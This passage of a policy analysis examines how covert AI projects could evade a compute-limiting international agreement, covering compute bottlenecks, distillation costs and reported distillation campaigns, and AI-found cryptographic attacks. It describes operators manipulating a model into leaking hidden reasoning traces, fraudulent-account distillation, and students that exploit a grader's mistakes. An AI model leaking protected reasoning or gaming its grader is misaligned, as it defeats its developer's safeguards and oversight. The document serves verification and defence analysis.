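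When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute, their first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the critical value of 1. In other checks it stayed between about 1.5 and 2.8. The second estimate stayed near or below zero in all of these checks. Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, describes these findings as inconclusive.

Companies' budgets give a cruder estimate of α, the exponent in the simple formula used earlier for covert projects. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If the rest is mostly compute and companies divide their budgets efficiently, a 1% increase in compute should raise research effort by around 0.67%, which corresponds to an α of about 0.67. A project with 0.5% of the open projects' research compute would then take 34 years to do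 one year of their work, compared with 14 years if α is 0.5. But budgets only show the effect of small changes in compute. How far the same rate holds for a project with a two-hundredth of the compute depends on σ, which is disputed.

### Cheaper experiments and the size of the frontier

A project with a fixed number of chips may still be able to run more experiments over time. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that experiments, not compute, are the input that matters. When algorithms become twice as efficient, researchers can train twice as many models of a given capability on the same chips. Better algorithms therefore increase the supply of both experiments and AI labor.

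A skeptic can answer that researchers need experiments close in size to the best current models, and that these experiments grow as fast as algorithms improve. Davidson replies that researchers may learn to extrapolate from smaller and smaller experiments. Davidson also points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips over the past ten years, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen sharply. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it apparently did not.

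The second reply is good evidence against a strict version of the bottleneck, but weaker evidence against the view that researchers need at least a few large experiments, since leading companies could always afford some. If scale-dependent innovations are important, growth in the size of training runs may also have hidden a slowdown in the discovery of new methods.

Forethought also calculates how fast software progress could become if labor were unlimited and compute stayed fixed. With equal weights on the two inputs, the limit is twice the current pace if σ is 0.5, four times if 0.67, 32 times if 0.83 and about 100 times if 0.87. Estimates of σ from other parts of the economy mostly fall in this range. Davidson considers a limit below ten times implausible, because AI researchers could improve every part of the process, design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. He therefore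 expects σ to lie between 0.83 and 1, a judgment informed by conversations with AI researchers. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow by a factor of 100,000 in under a year without more hardware.

The size of a near-frontier experiment depends on the agreement's cap on training runs. If leading models take 10^27 FLOP to train, an experiment at 1% of that size takes 10^25 FLOP, or 99 years on a single server. Under the Scher draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP, an experiment at 1% of the largest legal training run takes 10^22 FLOP, which one server can complete in 36 days. The 16 chips the draft allows outside monitored facilities can complete it in 18 days.

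A strict training-run cap thus removes much of the hidden project's disadvantage if the project only wants to improve models of the permitted size. The disadvantage returns if the project is preparing to leave the agreement and train at 10^27 FLOP, because it would have to rely on experiments 100,000 times smaller than the planned model and might choose the wrong methods.

### What the work of 2026 adds

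Recent models include more of the feedback between AI and AI research, but it's still unclear how much experiments hold that feedback back. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that software progress could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human labor only if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of AI models, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, although that figure has been rising.

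In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two researchers discuss possible bottlenecks, including experiments, data and training compute. They do not find the evidence for any of them "overwhelming" and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their uncertainty is a reason for caution about any agreement that relies on a shortage of compute to restrain hidden projects.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per chip. Both have to improve quickly for software progress to accelerate by itself. Such acceleration occurred in 49% of the simulations, and slow growth in efficiency was usually the tighter constraint. However, the model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which Tadepalli acknowledges is one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.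 The 49% figure therefore assumes that experiments are never in short supply.

Tadepalli's result is still relevant to verification, because some ways of running AI more efficiently are among the improvements that take the least compute to test. Programmers can check within minutes whether new code gives the same answer faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with this kind of work and less with new network designs, which take more compute to evaluate. They also note that these gains can run out. If a program already uses half of a chip's speed, further tuning can at most double its efficiency. A hidden project that made only these improvements would progress quickly and then stall, unless it could also test new designs or data.

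### An experiment that could settle it

Past publications cannot show what a team with few chips would have achieved, because leading researchers usually had more chips. A randomized trial could show this, and Whitfill and Wu plan trials to measure how well labor replaces compute. For verification, such a trial should also test whether the most successful methods work at a larger scale.

Suppose a leading company gave each of 30 comparable teams of people and AI agents its own cluster of 8, 80 or 800 H100s, randomly assigning ten teams to each size. Each team would have 100 days to make training more efficient, and the company would then train a 10^24 FLOP model with each team's best method. If it also varied the number of AI agents per team, it could estimate σ directly. The research would occupy 8,880 H100s for 100 days, and the 30 large runs would occupy about 8,700 for another 100 days.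 A company with a million H100-equivalents would need less than 1% of them at any one time.

If the teams with eight chips did nearly as well as those with 800, inspectors could not rely on finding hidden hardware to enforce a research limit. They would have to rely on witnesses and intelligence instead. If the small teams found little of value, the smallest worrying project might have hundreds of chips, and the parties could judge how accurate a chip register had to be.

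The small teams might also produce good ideas but be unable to tell which ones work at scale. A hidden project would then need occasional access to a larger cluster to test them, so inspectors at declared facilities should look closely at medium-sized runs that use unfamiliar methods. The trial would have to record the ideas each team rejected, since some might have succeeded in larger models.

Companies could provide part of the answer without a trial, because they have records of which small experiments led to larger ones and how often the gains held up. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how much compute they use for experiments in each area and how this changes over time. They found no public data on the inference that AI systems use while doing research.

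## How far distillation and AI-generated ideas reduce the need for compute

A project that cannot run large experiments has two other ways to improve its models. It can copy abilities from someone else's stronger model, or run AI systems that look for better methods mainly by reasoning. Both take far less compute than training a leading model. Copying mostly helps a project catch up, while a better method could also put it ahead.

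### How distillation works and what it costs

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually stronger. Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The developer picks a student that has already finished pre-training.
2. The developer sends the teacher many prompts in a chosen field, such as programming, and saves the answers. Where possible, it also saves the reasoning traces, the text in which the teacher works through a problem before answering.
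3. Software discards answers that are wrong or repetitive.
4. The developer trains the student to predict the saved text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word.

Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts problems and the training algorithm favors the attempts that score well.

A standard rule gives the cost of the fourth step:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

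The parameters are the model's weights. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and the training algorithm performs about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. For a student with 32 billion parameters and one billion tokens of text, the total is:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × 10^9 ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP

Eight H100s at 40% utilization finish this in about 17 hours. Training DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 20,000 times as much compute.

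Running a model takes only two operations per parameter for each token. A teacher that uses 200 billion parameters for each token would need about 4 × 10^20 FLOP to write the billion tokens. If the student's developer buys the answers from a company, that computation happens on the company's chips. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, the answers would cost $25,000.

The 17 hours leave out the student's own pre-training, which takes by far the most compute. If the original developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens, the same rule gives 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training. That is almost twice the cap in the Scher draft and would take one eight-chip server 19 years. A hidden project can skip this step by downloading a model whose weights are public. An agreement could stop developers from publishing stronger models, but it could not recall the copies people already have.

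### What companies say their rivals have copied

Americans have accused Chinese companies of distilling American models since at least January 2025, when David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, did so, according to Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic. In February 2026, it accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to query its model Claude, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It also accused Alibaba in June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, and gave a much higher figure for Alibaba in September, according to ThePrint.

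| Accused company | Announced | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | More than 13 million |
| Alibaba (April 22 to June 5) | June 2026 | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba (May to July) | September 2026 | More than 151 million |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so the figures should not be added together.

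Even these campaigns would have needed few chips for the copying itself. If each exchange yielded 2,000 tokens, MiniMax would have collected about 26 billion. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on them would take one eight-chip server 18 days. The largest figure for Alibaba would give about 300 billion tokens, and training on those would take seven months on the same server or 17 days on a hundred H100s.

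Anthropic argues that distillation at scale still requires advanced chips, and that export controls therefore limit it. The calculation only partly supports this, because chips matter a great deal for the student's pre-training and for any long period of reinforcement learning, but much less for the distillation step in between. Anthropic also has a stake in the argument, since it has consistently supported export controls.

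In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens and called distillation the core of their AI development. The agencies concluded that distillation had considerably shortened development and reduced its cost. Some details are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

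Defenders of the accused companies have said less about the particulars. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, told the *Global Times* that distillation is a widely used way to compress models, and that the accusations are meant to hold China back. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes him and adds that Alibaba had not replied to a request for comment. Distillation is widely used for this purpose, but that doesn't answer the charge that Alibaba used false accounts.

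It is harder to establish how much a student model gains from a teacher's outputs than how many queries were sent to the teacher. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reported Moonshot's claim that Kimi K3 performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Moonshot had trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. If both statements are right, a student can come close to one of the best available teachers, but we still don't know from them how good K3 would have been without the copied data.

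### Whether companies can protect the teacher

Companies increasingly try to hide their models' reasoning traces, because a student model can learn more from the steps of a solution than from the answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt, begun in early July 2026, to extract such traces. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the model until it reproduced the hidden reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering a database. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it offered no hard evidence for this.

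In November, OpenAI published test results in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. In its own simulated attacks, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. OpenAI also trained student models on programming and defensive security tasks. Students given the exact reasoning traces did better than those given only high-level summaries, even after a small amount of reinforcement learning.

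Another experiment suggests that hiding the traces gives less protection than this. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers usually test a defense right after distillation, although a real copier would keep training. When the team added reinforcement learning, simple attacks using easily obtained outputs improved the student's reasoning as much as attacks that extracted the full hidden traces.

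The two findings are compatible if the amount of later training matters. OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning, which may have been too little to correct for the poor data its student models started with. If so, hiding the traces would make copying take more compute, all of it on the copier's own chips, but wouldn't prevent it. That would help inspectors a little, but how much depends on how long the extra training has to run.

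### When a student can overtake its teacher

Distillation mostly transfers abilities the teacher model already has. If the teacher never solves a kind of problem, the developer has no correct solutions to copy. A student model also tends to improve mainly in the fields the prompts cover, which is why the campaigns against Claude concentrated on programming, reasoning and using software tools.

This limit has a different effect under each kind of agreement. The delays calculated earlier for a covert project under Plan A assume that the project makes its own progress. If it can query the open projects' models, it could stay much closer to them than those delays suggest, because each new public model would be a better teacher. Under a full halt, the available teachers stop improving, so distillation gives a covert project one large gain and then little more.

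A developer can combine distillation with search to train a model that outperforms its teacher. A model makes many attempts at a hard problem, a checker identifies the correct ones, and the developer trains the model on those. The trained model can then often solve in one attempt problems that used to take many, and the developer repeats the process with harder problems. DeepMind used a version of this method in 2017 to train its Go program AlphaGo Zero. The program started with random play, and DeepMind trained its network to match the stronger moves that search found.

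Most of the cost is in the search. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and suppose that failed attempts are as long as successful ones. The model needs 1/p attempts on average for each correct solution. Writing a token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, so:

search cost ÷ training cost = (2 ÷ p) ÷ 6 = 1 ÷ (3p)

The table gives the cost of collecting one billion tokens of correct solutions with a 32-billion-parameter model. The calculation uses 10% utilization, because chips usually work less efficiently when generating text than when training models.

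| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Search cost | Multiple of training cost | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.4 × 10^20 FLOP | 3.3 | 9 days |
| 1% | 6.4 × 10^21 FLOP | 33 | 3 months |
| 0.1% | 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP | 333 | 2.5 years |

A small project can train a model to outperform its teacher, but only on problems the model already solves occasionally. The project also needs a reliable way to check answers. Computers can test programs and verify formal proofs, but there is no comparable test for a good research plan.

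A strong teacher can partly fill this gap by grading the student's work. Some of the requests that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a rubric, so that the scores could be used for reinforcement learning. Recognizing a good answer is often easier than producing one, so a student trained this way might surpass its grader. But the student could also learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

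### What inference alone can discover

AI systems can also produce ideas that were not in any teacher's answers. The clearest example with a published cost in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) is an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Claude Mythos Preview found a previously unexploited symmetry in HAWK's underlying mathematical structure, which reduced the expected work needed to break the smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38.

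Several copies of the model worked together to read the literature, reason about the mathematics, run computations and write a program to test the attack. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly advised on organizing the work. The project took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers.

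That price gives a rough upper limit on the hardware. If an H100 costs an assumed $2.50 an hour:

$100,000 ÷ ($2.50 × 60 hours) ≈ 670 H100s

These would draw less than 1 MW, about as much as a large hospital. The true number was probably lower, since the price also has to cover Anthropic's other costs and any profit, but it could have been higher if Anthropic sold below cost.

The total is at most 40,000 chip-hours, which a project could spread over a longer period. The 16 chips that the Scher draft allows outside monitored facilities could do the work in about 15 weeks if the model fits in their memory. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would be too large for eight 80 GB H100s but would fit on 16.

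A second result took even less human direction. Mythos Preview made an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used encryption method, 200 to 800 times faster. The weakened version has seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling, and the full cipher remains secure. The model wrote about a billion tokens, again for roughly $100,000. If it used 200 billion parameters per token, writing them would take about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, or less than six days on eight H100s at 10% utilization. This excludes the compute for reading prompts and earlier notes, so the real figure is higher.

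AI systems have also answered open questions in pure mathematics. Anthropic lists several from the months before it published the HAWK attack. Google researchers used Gemini to resolve several problems posed by Paul Erdős. OpenAI researchers used GPT to resolve an especially hard Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when polynomial functions can be reversed.

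### Why a proof is cheaper than a training run

These discoveries are in fields where people can confirm that an idea is right without building anything large. A proof or a counterexample settles a mathematical conjecture. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack comes with code that runs in a few hours against a weakened test case. It also describes the attack as a clever extension of known tools that needed no fundamentally new mathematics.

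Checking an AI-generated idea can still be slow. Mythos Preview found the AES attack in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers, who were not cryptographers, needed nearly a month to become confident that it worked. The checking took people's time but used little compute.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that abundant AI labor will speed up research most where reasoning or simulation is enough, as in mathematics and computer science, and less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development. AI research includes both kinds of work. Researchers can quickly check whether code runs faster, but nobody can yet prove that a new network design or mix of data will produce a better model, so they have to test it by training models. A solution to an Erdős problem is good evidence that AI systems can have original ideas, but the solution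 has no obvious use in training language models.

Generating ideas with AI also takes compute. At 40% utilization, the HAWK project's 40,000 chip-hours would be enough for about 5.8 × 10^22 FLOP of training, or 58 experiments of 10^21 FLOP each. The median 2024 innovation on Barnett's list took only about twice that much compute. If ideas for better training methods take as much compute to generate as the HAWK attack did, a small project would use a large part of its compute generating them. Many will take less, since HAWK had already resisted expert attention, but in either case the project has replaced scarce researchers with chips.

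Inference would save compute if AI systems could predict which experiments will fail. A single server needs about a year to test a hundred ideas at 10^21 FLOP each. If only one in a hundred works, finding a good idea takes about a year on average. That would fall to about five weeks if an AI system could narrow the list until one in ten worked.

There is little evidence yet that models can judge ideas this well. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and models made errors of judgment in both of Anthropic's projects. One copy of Mythos Preview rejected the key idea for the HAWK attack as infeasible before another made it work. In the AES project, the model at first concluded that no improvement was possible. A researcher had to notice the mistake and push the model several times to keep looking for something difficult, though a person without specialist knowledge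 could have done this.

### How much research a fixed set of chips could do

An eight-chip server could complete fewer than two projects like HAWK in a year, at 40,000 chip-hours each. A hundred H100s could complete about 22, and the 500,000 H100-equivalents of the covert project in *AI 2040* could complete around 110,000. A project that large would have far more ideas than it could test at scale, while one with a single server might be short of both ideas and the compute to test them.

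These numbers would rise as models came to need less compute to run. Tadepalli treats such efficiency gains as population growth among automated researchers, because the same chips can run more of them. Tadepalli estimates how many times the supply of automated research doubles each time total research effort doubles. If the figure is above one, each round of progress adds more than enough research capacity to produce the next. The central estimate is 1.07, but the 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. Estimates of how quickly efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten.

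The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows. Acceleration became self-sustaining in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. A hidden project with a fixed number of chips could therefore stall or speed up sharply, and governments cannot predict which from present data.

More copies do not fully make up for a weaker model. Tadepalli points out that the usual economic models of research imply that enough first-year computer science students could outperform one of the field's best researchers, which is implausible. If some research tasks are beyond a model, running a thousand copies in parallel will not complete them. A project with only an old public model would be at a disadvantage even with plenty of chips, so it matters whether the strongest models stay out of its reach. Anthropic has only partly succeeded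 at this. In the cases described in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the only misuse of its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes, was one case of illicit distillation.

### Which signs of research would remain

The two routes remove different evidence, and it matters whether a project uses somebody else's model or its own copy.

| Route | What inspectors would no longer find | What they might still find |
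|---|---|---|
| Distilling a company's model over the internet | Most of the experiments and staff needed to develop the ability | Accounts, payments and unusual traffic at the company |
| Distilling a copied or downloaded model | The same, and the traffic | Chips to run the teacher and train the student |
| Repeated search and distillation | Reliance on a stronger teacher | Weeks or months of heavy inference, and the checkers |
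| Generating ideas by inference | Most of the specialist researchers | Heavy inference, and the experiments that test the ideas |

A single prompt in a distillation campaign can look harmless, but thousands of near-identical prompts, sent from many accounts and aimed at one ability, form a pattern that the model's developer can detect. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and saw the company redirect nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours. At 2,000 tokens per exchange, the billion tokens in the example above would take 500,000 exchanges. That is more than three times as many as in the DeepSeek campaign that Anthropic caught, though nobody knows how many campaigns of that size escaped notice.

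Detecting a distillation campaign has not reliably ended it. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests, and replaced banned accounts within hours, according to Just Security. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude, ThePrint reports. Because these requests come from real users, they lack the repetition that reveals other campaigns.

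A state that has its own copy of a strong model does not need to send any of this traffic. It could distill the model, use it to do research and keep the logs to itself, with a few technicians and one or two people directing the work. Inspectors would then have to look for the chips, and the number of chips would depend mainly on the experiments. One server could be enough to match the original model in a few fields, but developing new training methods and confirming that they work in large models would require tests on many more.

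## Whether the gains can be used without being seen

A new training method neither harms anyone nor benefits its discoverers until they train or run a model with it, which takes chips. People who think an agreement can survive some undetected experiments can therefore argue that inspectors only need to catch the use of a discovery, because using one takes more hardware than the research behind it.

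How much more depends on the discoverers' goal, which might be to train a model that rivals the best in the world, run a few copies of a model they already have, or offer one to millions of people.

### Training a new leading model

Training a leading model from scratch takes the most compute. Suppose a state hides 10,000 H100-equivalents. In 100 days at 40% utilization they perform 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so to match a model that took 10^27 FLOP, the state needs algorithms about 29 times as efficient as those the model's developers used. The wait for such algorithms is:

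years = log(FLOP of the target ÷ FLOP of the hidden run) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency)

If efficiency triples each year, a 29-fold gain takes about three years. With only 1,000 hidden chips, the state needs a 290-fold gain, which takes about five years.

A target of 10^27 FLOP is already slightly out of date. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but the forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5. It projects 2 × 10^28 FLOP by 2028. At threefold yearly progress, 10,000 hidden chips could match the 2026 figure after 3.3 years and the 2028 figure after 5.8.

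The yearly gain matters even more than the target, and estimates of it vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The highest figures are in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025. It tracks the least compute any developer had needed to reach each level of capability, and how fast that amount fell. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. The post forecasts about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

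The table shows how long a hidden project would have to wait before it could match a run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 8 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 8.9 years | 15 years | 27 years |
| 2.5-fold | 4.0 years | 6.5 years | 12 years |
| 3-fold | 3.3 years | 5.4 years | 9.8 years |
| 10-fold | 1.6 years | 2.6 years | 4.7 years |
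| 20-fold | 1.2 years | 2.0 years | 3.6 years |

Scale-dependent gains are the main reason to expect a long wait. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with compute, so measured efficiency rose as developers enlarged their training runs, even when nobody had invented anything new. A leading model of 2026 already has the transformer's full advantage. A hidden project needs new improvements to match it with fewer chips, and these may arrive more slowly than the threefold rate suggests. The first two rows of the table use Gundlach's rates for small models and for leading ones.

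The lowest rate probably understates the project's chances. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year for a small, fixed target, and the switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed nothing to it because GPT-2 was already a transformer.

The highest rates may not hold for a secret project either. MIRI's figures come from a period when developers could read each other's papers and train on the outputs of stronger models. A project hidden during a general halt would have no new papers or stronger models to learn from, so it would have to make most of the progress itself. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that developers with small budgets still catch up in the long run if any progress is shared across the field, though more slowly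 when leading companies keep their methods secret.

By the time the project catches up with today's best model, there may be a better one. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If that growth continued for 3.3 years, the largest open run would use about 200 times as much compute as the one the project had just matched. The reply is therefore stronger under an agreement that lets open projects advance than under one that stops them.

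A determined state could also shorten the wait by training for a year instead of 100 days, which would reduce the efficiency it needs by a factor of 3.65. If efficiency triples each year, the longer run saves 1.2 years of waiting but adds about nine months of training, so the project finishes only five or six months sooner.

The more chips a covert project has, the smaller the gain it needs to match the run. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out concealed facilities of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A project of that size would need only a fourfold gain, or little more than a year of progress. The covert project in *AI 2040*, which has 500,000 H100-equivalents, could match the run immediately if its scattered sites worked together without losing efficiency.

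If the state's discovery concerns post-training, it could also avoid training from scratch by applying the new method to a model it has downloaded or stolen. The Scher draft limits post-training to 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of its limit for a whole training run. A thousand H100s can do that much computation in three days, and a single server with eight of them can do it in a year.

For a full training run, the reply is fairly strong against a project with a few servers, which would probably have to wait most of a decade or longer. Other states would have perhaps one to four years against a project with 10,000 hidden chips, and little protection against a state that can hide 100,000.

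### Keeping new methods off declared clusters

A hidden project could skip most of this wait by training on declared chips. SpaceX's Colossus 2 alone has roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents and could perform 4 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, more than 100 times as much as 10,000 hidden chips could in the same time. Scher expects violators to find it attractive to do the forbidden research on small secret clusters and then use large monitored ones for the final training run.

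Scher proposes reviewing the methods used in declared training. Anyone who wanted to train a model on a monitored cluster, perhaps only above a certain size, would submit all the code to inspectors, who would mostly automate the review. A run would pass if every method in it was either known before the agreement or irrelevant to leading AI systems.

The review can't stop a project with a secret data center from using a new method, but it denies the project the largest clusters, and this handicap grows as those clusters do. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, counted the runs a site could complete in a month, and expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to complete more than 225 by the end of 2027. Without access to such a site, the project would also find it harder to test whether a method that worked in small experiments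 still works in a large model.

Inspectors would need a record of what was known when the agreement began. Leading companies keep many methods secret, so a company could present a new discovery as an old one it had never published. One of Scher's other mechanisms could help. Companies would enter their code in a cryptographically signed ledger that inspectors could audit later, and a company would need to explain any method missing from its first entries.

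Improvements in data are harder to catch. A new rule for adjusting the weights appears in the training code, but better-chosen text may look like any other text. Scher acknowledges that data improvements could be difficult to detect and that methods for verifying which data a developer used still need work. This gap is serious because Patel and Han found that better data had contributed more than better model designs. A hidden project could also use its improved model to write training text for a declared run, passing on some of its gains without revealing the method. Scher suggests limiting how much AI-generated text training data can contain, or which models can produce it.

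### Running a few copies

Once a project has a capable model, running it takes very little hardware. If the model uses 200 billion parameters for each token, an H100 at 10% utilization can generate about 250 tokens a second, which is enough for five copies generating 50 tokens a second each. One chip would support fewer copies on tasks that involve a lot of reading.

OpenAI's published figures give a second measure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, split its compute that year roughly evenly between inference and research, and served around one billion users. That is about 1,150 users for each H100-equivalent used for inference.

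| H100s | Power | Copies running at once | Users at OpenAI's 2025 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kW | 80 | 18,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 500 | 115,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 5,000 | 1.1 million |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 50,000 | 11 million |

The first row shows the largest cluster that the Scher draft allows outside monitored facilities. Eighty copies running around the clock work as many hours as 336 people with 40-hour weeks. A thousand chips would provide as many hours as 21,000 people. Hours are a poor measure of output if the copies all make the same mistakes or lack a skill the work requires, but even a small cluster could supply the labor for a research project or a hacking operation.

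Some harms require only a few copies of a model. One copy can advise a person who wants to make a biological weapon. A small group can search software for weaknesses, and 16 chips could have produced Claude's attack on HAWK in a few months. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* notes that the United States temporarily banned Claude Fable out of concern that people could use it for hacking and terrorism.

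Other harms would still require something visible. A state that used AI to design better drones or robots would have to build them in factories, and rivals might notice the factories even if they never found the chips. This protection is weaker if the model produces something that works as soon as it is finished, such as a program for breaking into computers.

Scher considers letting monitored chips run only approved models. This would stop a project from running its own model openly on declared hardware, but the closest precedent, copy-protection software for films and music, has a poor record. Inspectors could also scan what the models read and write. Because inference takes so few chips, Scher thinks scanning would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster.

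A discovery that lets an existing model run with less computation doesn't even require a training run. The project can use it immediately on the chips it already has. Prices suggest that such savings can be large. Alexander puts the yearly fall in the price of inference at about 98%. If the hardware needed for a task fell as quickly, a job that needs 1,000 chips now would need only 20 a year later. The fall in price probably overstates the hardware savings, since it also reflects better chips and competition between companies.

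The reply is weak for this use. Inspectors are most likely to detect a new model during training. If they miss the training, or if the project has stolen the weights, they are unlikely to find the few chips that run the model.

### Serving millions of people

OpenAI used about 870,000 H100-equivalents to serve a billion users, and they draw almost a gigawatt. Nobody could hide that much hardware for long. But at the same ratio, a service for ten million people needs only about 8,700, too few for satellites to detect reliably. People would notice such a service mainly through its customers, who have to know that it exists, reach it over a network and usually pay for it. Competitors and journalists can sign up too.

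The company could still hide how it made the model. Scher therefore proposes that outside evaluators test models for unexplained gains in capability. If an agreement freezes both compute and research, capability should hardly rise, so a clear improvement means someone has evaded at least one of the limits. These tests are most useful when inspectors can see little of how companies develop their models.

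Capability evaluations are much less useful under an agreement that slows research without stopping it. Evaluators would have to know how much improvement to expect, and current estimates of yearly efficiency gains range from below 2-fold to 60-fold. A company whose model had improved as if its training were ten times as efficient could call this ordinary progress, so a surprising score can justify an investigation but can't prove a violation. Scher adds that researchers have no strong basis for predicting capability from the inputs to training, and that models are getting better at recognizing when someone is testing them.

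Evaluators also need access to the model. A government could use fewer than 100 chips to serve an unreleased model to 100,000 of its own officials, and no outsider could sign up to test it. With so many users, though, somebody might reveal what the model can do. The reply is therefore strongest for public services, moderately strong for wide use inside a government, and very weak if only a few dozen trusted people have access.

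### Discoveries that wait for the agreement to end

A state can also keep its discoveries unused until the agreement collapses, when it no longer has to hide anything. Scher's review of training code would have delayed their use but not prevented it.

Suppose the state has one million H100-equivalents. At 40% utilization, they perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP a day. With the methods known when the agreement began, they would need about 19 months to train a model equal to the 2 × 10^28 FLOP model expected for 2028. If the state had secretly made training ten times as efficient, the same chips would need 58 days. Other governments would have much less time to respond, and those that had obeyed the research limit could not catch up quickly by racing.

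The size of this advantage depends partly on how long the agreement lasts. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander uses arms control as a guide to how long that might be. The START and New START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades before tensions over Ukraine led to New START's suspension in 2023. It expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. At 26% a year, the low end of the AI Futures Project's example for a covert project during a halt, a small hidden project's algorithms would improve 1.6-fold in two years, tenfold in ten and a thousandfold in thirty. Few projects could keep up even that modest pace for thirty years, but a long agreement is still more exposed to stored discoveries than a short one.

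Stored methods are also less reliable than ones tested at scale, because the project would have tried them only in small models. Some would fail in the first large run after the collapse, and the state could lose weeks finding out which. This reduces the expected advantage but doesn't remove it, because the state could run many medium-sized tests on its newly freed chips before committing to a large run.

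An agreement can make such a collection harder to start by protecting the secrets companies already have. Scher notes that this would delay secret projects at first but give no continuing assurance that they had not advanced, and that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure. Inspectors will see a state use its stored discoveries, but too late to help, because by then the state no longer cares whether anyone sees.

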